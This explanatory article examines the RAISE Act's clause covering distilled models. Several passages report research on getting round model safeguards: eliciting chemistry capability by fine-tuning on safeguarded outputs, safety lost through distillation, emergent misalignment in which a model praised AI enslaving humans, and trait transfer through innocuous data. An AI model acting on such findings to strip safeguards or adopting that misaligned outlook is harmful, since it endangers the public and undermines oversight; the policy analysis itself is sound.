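# Knowledge distillation as a coverage trigger in New York's RAISE Act

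## The RAISE Act, training compute and knowledge distillation

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a New York State law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models, called "frontier models" in its text. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered very large models and certain smaller models that a developer had made from a very large one by knowledge distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs or internal scores of another, so that it takes on the other's abilities. The replacement text, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 and which applies from 1 January 2027, does not contain the provision on distilled models.

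### The Act in brief

Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) on 5 March 2025. State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's bill of the same title (2025) on 27 March. The legislative tracker Open States, in *S 6953* (2025), lists Senate amendments on 3 and 9 June and passage by both houses on 12 June. The bill did not go to Governor Hochul until 9 December, and she signed it ten days later.

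Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the condition that legislative leaders introduce changes to it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes this procedure, which New York calls chapter amendments. The governor signs the bill as it stands, and in return legislative leaders introduce a second bill with the agreed changes. The second bill for the RAISE Act, S8828 of the New York State Senate (2026), repealed the whole article that Hochul had just signed and replaced it with a new one. Hochul signed S8828 on 27 March 2026 as chapter 96 of that year's laws, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

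Three texts therefore go by the name "RAISE Act": the bill as its sponsors introduced it in March 2025 (the March text), the bill that passed in June and became law in December (the passed text), and the replacement of March 2026 (the amended Act). They are easy to confuse. The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), came out on the day of the signing, but the new oversight office and the $3 million fines for repeat violations that it describes are in the agreed amendments, not in the bill that Hochul signed that day.

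The passed text imposed duties only on "large developers", roughly those companies that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train frontier models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in its final print S6953-B, required such a company to write and implement a safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. The company had to publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. It also had to record its tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the testing, and to keep those records while the model was in use and for five years afterwards.

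After release, a large developer still had to review the protocol every year and report any safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), within 72 hours of learning of it. The strictest rule was a ban on putting a frontier model into use where that would pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The term covered at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a frontier model had caused or materially enabled. The model also had to have contributed to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI model had to have acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one.

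All of this depended on whether a model was a frontier model, which the passed text defined in two ways. Paragraph (a) covered any model "trained using greater than 10^26 computational operations" if its compute cost was also above $100 million. Compute cost was essentially the market price of the computing used in the final training run. Paragraph (b) added any model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" that met paragraph (a), if the distilled model's own compute cost "exceeds five million dollars". Paragraph (b) set no minimum number of operations, so a model trained with far fewer than 10^26 could still count.

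### Why laws count operations

Legislators worry about what frontier models can do, but capability is hard to write into a statute. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and tests of a finished model are slow and open to argument. Several regulators have therefore settled on training compute, which a developer knows in advance. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while training a model, not the speed at which they do so.

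The figure in the large-model test is 10^26 operations, or a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the Nvidia A100 as a yardstick. This data-centre chip, released in 2020, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, one chip would need roughly 10,000 years to reach 10^26, and 40,000 chips would need about three months. Real training runs would take longer because they fall short of a chip's rated speed.

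The argument for using training compute is that it correlates indirectly with potential for harm. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, in how a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls as training compute increases. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to have more potential for harm, both because they are more useful to someone with bad intentions and because more people come to rely on them. Since these are only tendencies, Heim and Koessler call training compute an imperfect proxy. They defend it largely on practical grounds. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares small firms.

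For these reasons they recommend using a compute threshold as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and they advise against using it alone to decide what safeguards a developer must adopt. New York's number was already familiar from earlier rules. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how regulation might treat the computing a model uses after training, compares the existing thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report on models above 10^26.

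Training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, which can rise without a matching rise in compute. Training methods become more efficient each year, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model. A model can also make up for a smaller training run by working longer on each question. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples many answers.

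Heim and Koessler would leave post-training, the refinement that follows the main training run, out of the operation count, partly because it usually adds only about 1% to the total. But they also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, which seems to weaken their recommendation. If 1% more compute can improve a model that much, the operation count is misleading in the very cases where a regulator would most want it to be reliable.

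Distillation similarly makes compute a less reliable proxy. Heim and Koessler tie compute to capability "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", and distillation changes how the model is trained. The smaller model learns from a signal produced by training the larger model, but a count of the smaller model's own operations leaves out that training.

### How distillation works

Knowledge distillation takes its name from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), a paper by Google researchers Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. They wanted to put the abilities of a large, slow model, or of a group of models, into one small enough to serve many users. The large model is now usually called the teacher and the small one the student.

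They started from the observation that a trained model produces more than an answer. Given a photograph of a car, an image classifier assigns a probability to every possible label, and the probabilities of the wrong labels are informative too. The chance of mistaking a BMW for a garbage truck may be tiny, but it is many times the chance of mistaking it for a carrot. These ratios reflect what the teacher model has learned about which things resemble each other. An ordinary training label, such as "BMW", doesn't contain this information.

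The first step is to get the probabilities out of the teacher in a usable form. For each possible answer *i* the teacher computes a raw score, the logit *v*<sub>i</sub>, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(v_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j/T)}$$

*T* is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution, so the small probabilities become large enough to learn from. Suppose a teacher gives the three labels scores of 10, 4 and 0, and a half-trained student gives them 5, 0 and 0.

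| Label | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 5 | Student, T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 99.75% | 69.6% | 57.6% |
| Garbage truck | 0.25% | 21.0% | 21.2% |
| Carrot | 0.005% | 9.4% | 21.2% |

At a temperature of 1, the teacher's output is almost the same as the label alone. At 5, it is clear that the teacher assigns a higher probability to the truck than to the carrot, and that the student's output doesn't distinguish between them.

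In the second step the student adjusts its own scores to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far it is from its targets. Hinton and colleagues used a weighted average of two terms:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log q_i\Big) + \lambda\,\big(-\log q_c^{(T=1)}\big)$$

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> and *q*<sub>i</sub> are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at the raised temperature, *c* is the correct label, and λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. The first term compares the student with the teacher. The second compares the student with the correct label at the normal temperature, and Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results by giving it a much smaller weight. Raising the temperature shrinks the teacher's influence on each adjustment by a factor of about *T*², and multiplying by *T*² offsets this.

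In the example, the sum in the first term is 0.855. Its minimum is 0.802, which it would reach if the student matched the teacher exactly. The direction of each adjustment depends on the gap between the two models' probabilities. The student's probability for BMW is 12 percentage points too low, so training raises that score. Its probability for carrot is almost 12 points too high, so training lowers that score. The score for garbage truck barely moves because its probability is already nearly right. Training on the label alone would have lowered the scores for garbage truck and carrot by equal amounts, so the student would have learned nothing about the difference between them.

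Hinton and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large network's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In a second experiment, they removed every image of a 3 from the small network's training material. After they corrected a single setting that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s only from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

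### From labels to language models

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so the 2015 method applies directly, with the possible next tokens as the labels. The student learns to match the teacher's distribution at every position in a text. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the loss as the same kind of sum, taken over the vocabulary. In this form the method needs the teacher's probabilities, which a company normally has in full only for its own models and for models whose weights are public.

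A simpler variant needs only text. The teacher generates responses to a large set of prompts, and the student trains on them as it would on human-written text, learning to predict each token the teacher chose. Each response shows only the chosen token at each position and omits the other likely ones, so a single example teaches less than a full distribution would. The method is attractive because anyone who can prompt the teacher can collect the training data. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told US senators that producing training data this way is now a common use of distillation, somewhat different from the 2015 form. In this context, she said, the word means prompting one model for outputs that serve as training data for another (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

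The amount of ability a student gains through distillation varies. Song and Zheng cite earlier research in which students closely imitated a teacher's style but still lagged in underlying competence. When the student's size and training budget are fixed, better teachers produce better students up to a point, after which further improvement in the teacher can make the student worse.

Training on a teacher's finished text has another drawback. A language model generates each token based on the tokens before it. In training, those earlier tokens all come from the teacher, but in use the student has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. If it takes a wrong step in a mathematical proof, it reaches a point that none of the teacher's solutions cover, and it has no training in how to recover. Song and Zheng cite a result from research on imitation learning that, in the worst case,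 a small error rate at each step leads to a total error that grows with the square of the number of steps.

On-policy distillation is a response to this problem. The student writes its own attempt, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token at that point. In one common version, training uses the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's probability and the student's. Suppose the student chose a token it had given a probability of 50%, and the teacher would have given it 5%. The logarithm of 0.05/0.5 is about −2.3, and the negative sign means that training makes the token less likely in that position. If the teacher had given the token a higher probability than the student did, the sign would be positive and training would make the token more likely. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares learning from a teacher's own text to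 watching a grandmaster play, in positions that a novice will rarely reach. It compares on-policy distillation to having a teacher grade each of one's own moves.

A low grade marks a token as poor but doesn't identify a better one, so some versions add the teacher's preferred alternatives. The teacher can also give bad guidance when it has to continue from a muddled passage that it would not have written. Song and Zheng treat the teacher's reliability on such passages as an open question.

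Most distillation is ordinary product engineering. A smaller model costs less to run and answers faster. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which is mainly about outsiders copying the company's models without permission, says leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Toner gives the example of Google's Gemini Flash series, which Google distils from its larger Gemini models.

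## Why lawmakers wanted small distilled models covered

Paragraph (b) of the frontier-model definition, the distillation clause, exists mainly because of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a small reported training cost. Bores introduced the RAISE Act in March, and he said that spring in *The RAISE Act*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the clause was "largely in response to DeepSeek".

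### What the sponsors said

Bores told the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, that developers were training many new models on larger ones, and that these posed their own risks. He said a student model could perform about as well as its teacher, and across as broad a range of tasks. He did not want a law that would "just apply to the first movers" while others, especially overseas, introduced similar levels of risk.

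Fairness between companies was a reason to cover distilled models, as well as danger. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, an opinion piece from later in 2025, Bores imagined a company that spends six months on safety testing and loses market share to a rival that spends three. In the next cycle, both spend three. The piece does not mention distillation, but a company that copied a competitor's model this way and had none of the competitor's legal duties would add to the pressure to shorten testing.

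Labenz pressed Bores on what the Act would lose if legislators deleted the clause. Bores answered that the law would then cover only models above 10^26 operations and $100 million, and nothing like DeepSeek. Labenz then suggested a slightly different purpose, which Bores accepted. The clause would catch a company that works at large scale but uses distillation to keep each of its models below the main threshold while matching the abilities of models above it. The first concern is a newcomer that borrows a leader's abilities, and the second is a rich company that arranges its training to avoid the law.

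By Bores's own account, the clause would not have covered the DeepSeek model that prompted it. He said that DeepSeek had trained that model on OpenAI's o1, but that o1 had not reached 10^26. It was therefore not a frontier model, and a model distilled from it would not count as one either. (He spoke of 10^26 "parameters", the adjustable numbers inside a model, but the bill's threshold is in operations.) He also stated as fact that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's model, which was in dispute. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* describes it as an accusation by OpenAI that DeepSeek had trained its model on ChatGPT. Bores was legislating for future cases, and American developers have continued to report them. In 2026 Anthropic claimed that Alibaba had extracted abilities from its Claude models, according to CSIS's *Illinois Mandates Third-Party Audits of Frontier Labs and Trump Lifts Export Controls*.

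A published summary of *Meet the Politician the AI Industry Is Trying to Stop*, a December 2025 episode of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast featuring Bores, describes distillation as a technique China uses to get around American export controls on computing power. The summary doesn't attribute the remark to anyone, but it fits the rest of Bores's case. Export controls and compute thresholds both rest on the assumption that a developer can't build a leading model without a great deal of computing power. If distillation makes that assumption false, it is a problem for both policies.

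The sponsors' other statements were about the Act in general. In their legislative memo, they cited tests in which models tried to replicate themselves, according to *New York Poised to Enact First of Its Kind AI Safety Law* (2025), a guide for businesses by the law firm Fisher Phillips. In *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), Gounardes asked whether any parent would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags. The Cognitive Revolution interview remains the fullest public explanation of why the clause was included.

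### The argument written out

Bores was talking, not writing a proof, and some of the steps in his case are only implied. Written out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A compute threshold picks out dangerous models only while training compute tracks capability.
2. A student can acquire much of its teacher's capability for far less training compute than the teacher needed.
3. What the student acquires includes the abilities that make the teacher dangerous.
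4. The teacher's safeguards may not come with them.

Therefore a law that stops at 10^26 operations misses some of the models it is meant to cover.

Bores's remarks on distillation do not include the claim that a student model may lose its teacher's safeguards. Anthropic made that claim about unauthorised copies in its 2026 statement on distillation attacks. The case for covering students does not depend on it, since a student as dangerous as its teacher belongs under the same law even if it is equally well guarded. But if the student does lose the safeguards, a law that covers only the teacher leaves out the more dangerous model.

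DeepSeek is a good example of the first premise but a weaker one of the second. According to DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per training token. By that rule, training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of New York's threshold, yet DeepSeek found the model comparable to the leading closed models of the time.

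The same technical report attributes the savings mainly to engineering. The model uses only a small part of its 671 billion parameters at each step, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at low precision. The company also distilled reasoning ability into V3 from another of its own models. If OpenAI's accusation is right, OpenAI's outputs helped too, but nobody outside DeepSeek can say by how much. To the extent that the savings came from engineering, another developer could repeat them without distilling anything, and the clause would not apply.

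### How much compute distillation saves

The legal version of this argument appeared shortly before the bill. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined ways to make a model more capable without a matching increase in training compute. They grouped distillation with two related methods from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In kickstarting, trained programs demonstrate a task to a new one. Reincarnation is a broader term for reusing earlier programs so that a new one does not start from scratch. Neither the 2023 executive order nor the EU's AI Act addressed any of these three methods.

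They measure the benefit with "adjusted compute", a term from earlier work by Matthew Barnett for the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance from scratch. Dividing adjusted compute by the compute actually used gives the saving. A ratio of 1 means that reuse saved no compute, and a ratio of 10 means that reaching the same performance from scratch would have taken ten times as much.

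Pistillo and Villalobos describe two ways in which a company could exploit this. In the first, the company has a model below the threshold and wants a better one. Training a larger model from scratch would exceed the threshold, but they suggest that distilling from the existing model might yield the same improvement with few enough operations to stay under it. In the second, the company has a teacher above the threshold that it uses only internally, and it distils this "incognito" teacher into a smaller model that it sells. They note that whether this would work depends on whether regulators check for models used only internally. The New York clause could cover the second arrangement, because it applied to students of any teacher above the threshold, whoever had trained that teacher, but it could not cover the first, in which the teacher is also below the threshold.

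They estimate that distillation can cut the training compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. At that rate, a student model could match a model trained with 10^26 operations while using only 10^25, well below New York's threshold. The evidence behind the figure is of several kinds.

A distilled model (the student) can be much smaller than the model whose outputs it learns from (the teacher). TinyBERT, a small language model from 2019, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, Google's BERT, and DistilBERT is 40% smaller. Orca, which Microsoft researchers trained on the outputs of ChatGPT and GPT-4, has 13 billion parameters and used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. Pistillo and Villalobos reason from such cases that if students can be about ten times smaller than their teachers, developers can get comparable abilities with up to ten times less compute.

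That step is shaky, because they say elsewhere in the same paper that developers normally increase training data in proportion to a model's size. Compute depends on both, so by that rule a model a tenth of the size would use about a hundredth of the compute, not a tenth. But developers often train small models on far more data than that, which raises the figure. The smaller size also counts as a saving only if the student performs as well as its teacher. TinyBERT kept an impressive 97% or so of BERT's score on a standard set of language tests, but those tests were much narrower than anything New York's legislators were worried about.

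Only one of the survey's language-model comparisons measures how much compute each method needs to reach the same performance. In that comparison, which uses data from *MiniLLM*, a 2023 study of distillation, the best students matched undistilled models with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Other figures in the survey are larger, including a student of Meta's LLaMA2-7B made with 50 times less compute. The support for a figure near ten comes largely from reinforcement learning. A kickstarted program matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps, and reincarnated programs needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match their predecessors, but only two to five times less to surpass them.

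| Assumed saving | Compute a student needs to match a 10^26 model |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 4 × 10^25 |
| 10 times | 10^25 |
| 50 times | 2 × 10^24 |

Every row falls below the 10^26 threshold, so the argument hardly depends on which estimate is right, though the answer makes a big difference to how far below the threshold a legislator would need to look. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure compute savings, and the models in those experiments were much smaller than a frontier model.

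Busbridge and colleagues at Apple (2025) later measured the trade-off in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss from its size, its amount of training data and the quality of its teacher. They found that distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which grows with the size of the student, and that ordinary training catches up beyond that point. If a developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, it generally does better to use all the compute to train the student directly. Distillation is worthwhile if the teacher already exists or will serve many students.

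Distillation still requires a large training run to produce the teacher, and the student's developer benefits when someone has already paid for it. Bores described a similar situation, in which a first mover uses the compute and a follower gets much of the result. The need for that run also suggests that a company would be unlikely to train a giant teacher merely to escape regulation on a single small product, although a company that already has a teacher for its own use loses nothing by distilling a small product from it for that purpose.

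### The reasoning models of 2025

The student models that DeepSeek released in January 2025 come closer to what the legislators had in mind. DeepSeek-R1 works through problems at length before answering. DeepSeek used it to generate about 800,000 training examples, then trained six smaller open models on them without reinforcement learning. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports results on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four choices each.

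| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student, 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3% | 49.9% |

The largest student in the table kept most of its teacher's advantage. DeepSeek also trained a model of the same size with reinforcement learning instead of distillation, and that model reached only 47% on AIME. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) includes a similar comparison for an 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 hours of processor time and produced a score of 67.6% on AIME 2024, while on-policy distillation took 1,800 hours and produced a score of 74.4%.

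These reductions in computation are large, but they apply only to the last stage of training. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student began as a Qwen model that Alibaba had already trained on 18 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb above, that took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than DeepSeek had used to train V3, the model underneath R1. The student had fewer parameters than its teacher, but about as much computation went into it. DeepSeek showed that a developer with a decent model can add a leading model's way of reasoning to it with little further computation. That finding is narrower than the premise that a student needs far less computation overall, but it may be more worrying, since decent models with public weights are easy to get.

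### What students fail to pick up

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues, 2023) gave good reason at the time to doubt that distillation transferred much capability. The researchers trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters rated about 70% of the resulting outputs as good as ChatGPT's or better, but on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the training had barely narrowed the gap to ChatGPT. The models had learned to give confident, well-organised answers. They did improve on particular tasks when the training data concentrated on those tasks, but the researchers concluded that starting with a better model helped more than additional imitation.

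Later work qualifies that finding. Microsoft trained Orca on GPT-4 answers that explained their reasoning, and it matched ChatGPT on a set of difficult reasoning problems. DeepSeek trained its student models on long worked solutions and started from much stronger base models. Short answers contain little information about how the teacher model reached them, so the earlier failure probably had as much to do with the training text as with distillation itself.

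Distilled models' abilities have remained uneven, however. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored six times as high as GPT-4o on competition mathematics but slightly lower on science. The smallest student also beat GPT-4o at mathematics, but its science score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) shows an even sharper contrast in a 14-billion-parameter model whose training relied heavily on text generated with GPT-4o. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on GPQA, 56.1% to 50.6%, and on a mathematics test, but it scored only 3% on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, while GPT-4o scored 39.4%.

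A small model can store fewer facts than a large one, even when it is distilled. Reasoning seems to need less capacity than factual knowledge does. Bores was therefore too generous when he described students as equal to their teachers in breadth as well as performance, at least for small students of that period. It is harder to say how much the missing facts protect anyone, because a model with access to a search engine can look many of them up.

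Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single high-end gaming processor matched the leading models of six to twelve months earlier. It cautioned that small models may do better on benchmarks than in real use. The estimate reflects all sources of improvement, not just distillation, so it supports the first premise, that small models were reaching levels that had recently needed very large ones, more directly than the second.

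### Whether dangerous abilities carry over

In his opinion piece, Bores names the dangers he wanted the RAISE Act to address, chiefly engineered pathogens and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. He cites research showing that AI can help non-experts understand how to make risky pathogens. He also cites an exercise in which MIT students without a science background used chatbots and, in under an hour, identified viruses that could cause a pandemic and ways to obtain them.

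That exercise dates from 2023. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, no known model had passed 10^26 operations even by the end of 2024, so every chatbot the MIT students used was below New York's threshold. This could be an argument for looking at smaller models, but the exercise doesn't settle whether the students could have found the same information without a chatbot. That matters because Bores told Labenz that a developer should not be liable where a model gives only the high-level overview a person could find with Google, and that the Act was about models that make a material difference.

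Kaunismaa and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, tested the transfer of dangerous ability more directly. Because a well-guarded teacher refuses dangerous requests and so should not supply dangerous training data, they asked leading models only harmless questions from fields close to hazardous chemical synthesis. They then trained open models on the answers. This closed about 40% of the gap between the original open model and a leading model without restrictions. More capable teachers and more training data produced larger gains.

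This is probably the most important of these results for the clause, because it suggests that a student model can become more dangerous even if its teacher never answered a dangerous question. But 60% of the gap remained, the result covers only one field, and it doesn't show whether a person could carry out the synthesis in a laboratory.

However, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), by Lee, Foote, Infanger and colleagues, found that distillation can help remove unwanted abilities. Developers can train a model to stop displaying such an ability, but it usually remains in the model and comes back after a little further training. Lee and colleagues distilled models trained this way into students whose weights started out partly or wholly random. The students acquired the teachers' general abilities, but the suppressed ability was much harder to restore because the teachers never displayed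 it for the students to learn.

The two results differ mainly in where the student starts. Kaunismaa and colleagues used open models that already had a fair amount of chemistry knowledge but needed help using it. The students in the other experiment had far less to build on. Starting with a capable open model is now the cheapest and most common way to distil a language model, so the more worrying result is also the more typical one. But a developer who distils its own model and wants to leave something out has a reasonable chance of succeeding. The premise that dangerous abilities carry over therefore describes a tendency, and whether it holds depends on what the developer is trying to do.

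### What happens to the safeguards

The developer of a leading model trains it to refuse certain requests, which changes the model's weights. The developer also runs safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous conversations and staff who close abusers' accounts. Distillation does not copy these outside safeguards, so anyone who releases a student model has to rebuild them. If the release includes the weights, users can run the model without them.

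Most distillation data consists of useful answers, because those are what developers want from a teacher. A student might learn to refuse harmful requests if the data also shows its teacher refusing them, but training on useful answers can weaken even the refusals the student had at the start. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou et al., 2025) compared a DeepSeek student with the Llama model from which DeepSeek had made it, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, and found that the student was less safe. The paper also found that when models did answer harmful questions, the stronger reasoners gave more harmful answers.

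It takes very little training to change a model's behaviour this much. Labenz described a project he had contributed to, in which researchers trained an OpenAI model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code for about $25. The model became broadly malicious, talking of AI enslaving humans and of wanting dinner with Hitler, a result the researchers called emergent misalignment. Labenz cited the project to reassure listeners that experiments of that size fell far below the Act's cost thresholds. If the concern is lost safeguards, it is also a reason to doubt those thresholds, because a model can lose its safeguards through training that costs far less.

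A teacher model can sometimes pass good or bad behaviour to its student through data that seems unrelated to that behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues made a teacher model favour owls, then had it write only sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. A teacher with harmful tendencies could pass those on in the same way, even after the researchers had filtered the numbers. The effect disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A company that distils within its own family of models may therefore transfer traits unintentionally, while an outsider with a different base model would not pick up the teacher's hidden traits.

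The safeguards premise is thus strongest for the newcomer that Bores worried about. A leading laboratory that distils its own model usually gives the student its own safety training before release. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, which MultiState lists among such in-house students, need not have lacked safeguards. The Act would have legally required the developers of such models to do what they were mostly doing already, which was Bores's stated aim for the Act as a whole.

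### Why distillation in particular

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that some small models deserve attention, not that a law should single out distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos list three other ways around a compute threshold. A developer can give a finished model extensive further training, known as fine-tuning. It can expand a small trained model into a larger one, which saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. Or it can let the model work longer on each question, which both they and *Beyond Training* estimate can reduce training compute by a factor of about 100. That is a larger saving than any Pistillo and Villalobos attribute to distillation. A legislator concerned only with capable models below 10^26 operations would have had at least as much reason to write a clause about letting models work longer.

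Bores did not give Labenz a reason for preferring distillation to these methods, beyond the example of DeepSeek, but there is a reasonable one. With the other methods, a regulator sees a model below the threshold and has to guess whether it is as capable as one above it. If the model was distilled from a frontier model, the regulator can start from what that teacher can do, and the law already treats the teacher as dangerous. Pistillo and Villalobos rely on the same connection in one of their proposals, which would regulate a student whenever its teacher exceeds the threshold.

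The drawback is that a model's link to its teacher shows where its abilities came from but not how many it acquired. A 1.5-billion-parameter student that does well at competition mathematics and little else has the same kind of teacher as a 32-billion-parameter student that nearly matches that teacher. In the March text, the New York State Assembly addressed this by defining distillation to require that the smaller model have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one.

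## What the bill meant by "knowledge distillation"

The passed text kept the capability requirement from March, so a small model counted as distilled only if it could do roughly what its teacher could. The requirement is part of a one-sentence definition, section 1420(8), which has the same wording in the New York State Assembly and New York State Senate prints. The sentence has four parts:

1. The method is a "supervised learning technique".
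2. It uses "a larger artificial intelligence model" or that model's output.
3. It trains a smaller model.
4. The smaller model has "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one.

A model that did not meet all of these requirements was outside the distillation clause, however capable it was. No court is likely to rule on what the sentence means, because the amended Act dropped the provision on distilled models (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The available readings come from law firms and commentators, and several omit or change part of the sentence. Eden (2026), in *New York’s RAISE Act*, left out the word "supervised". DLA Piper (2025) left out both that word and the capability requirement, so that any use of a frontier model to train a smaller one seemed to count. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) quoted the sentence in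 full but paraphrased "capabilities" as "performance".

### A supervised learning technique

In supervised learning, a developer trains a model on inputs paired with the target outputs it should produce. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own outputs and is trained on scores for them. Training a student model on answers its teacher generated is a clear case of supervised learning. So is the original 2015 distillation method, which uses the teacher's probabilities as targets.

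On-policy distillation, in which the student model generates text and the teacher model scores each token, is harder to classify. Thinking Machines lists it separately from both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The company runs it on its reinforcement-learning code, and switching to it can take as little as a one-line change. But the company also cites an older method, DAgger, as an inspiration, and describes DAgger as a repeated form of supervised fine-tuning.

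In another version, the teacher supplies its whole probability distribution at each point in the student's text, and the student trains to match it. Song and Zheng note that this can keep the targets of the 2015 method and change only whose text the student learns from. A court could easily have called that supervised. It would have had more trouble with the version that scores only the token the student chose, which *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the most common in earlier work. The definition could therefore have covered one developer and not another, even if both used on-policy distillation for the same purpose, because they used different formulas.

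A larger model can also be used only to grade the student's finished answers, and the student then learns from the grades by reinforcement learning. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) includes this in what people now call distillation. But the student never receives an output to copy, so it is hard to call the method supervised in any meaningful sense. Anthropic reported in 2026 that DeepSeek had given Claude grading tasks that made it work as a reward model. The clause that Bores wrote in response to DeepSeek would probably not have covered this technique on its own.

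Developers often combine these methods, which would have made the word "supervised" less of an obstacle to coverage. In the Qwen3 experiment described above, a supervised round of ordinary distillation brought the student to 55.0% on the AIME mathematics test before on-policy distillation raised its score further. The developer had therefore used a supervised technique, but it could still have argued that this round alone did not produce a model with similar capabilities. The wording allows that argument, although a court that looked at the finished model would have rejected it.

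### A larger model or its output

The word "output" was the broadest part of the definition. It covered both a company that could see the teacher model's internal probabilities and one that could only buy the teacher's text. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) lists corrections, critiques and preferences among what a text-only teacher can provide, and all of these are output. The definition applied whether or not the developer had permission to use the output, and it set no minimum amount. A developer that trained on a published collection of a teacher's answers would have used its output even if it never sent the teacher a prompt.

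Taken literally, the same words might cover almost every new language model, because the web is full of text that large models wrote. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that it trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books. DeepSeek added that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that its model might have gained knowledge from them indirectly. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that its base model would have taken in AI-generated text already online.

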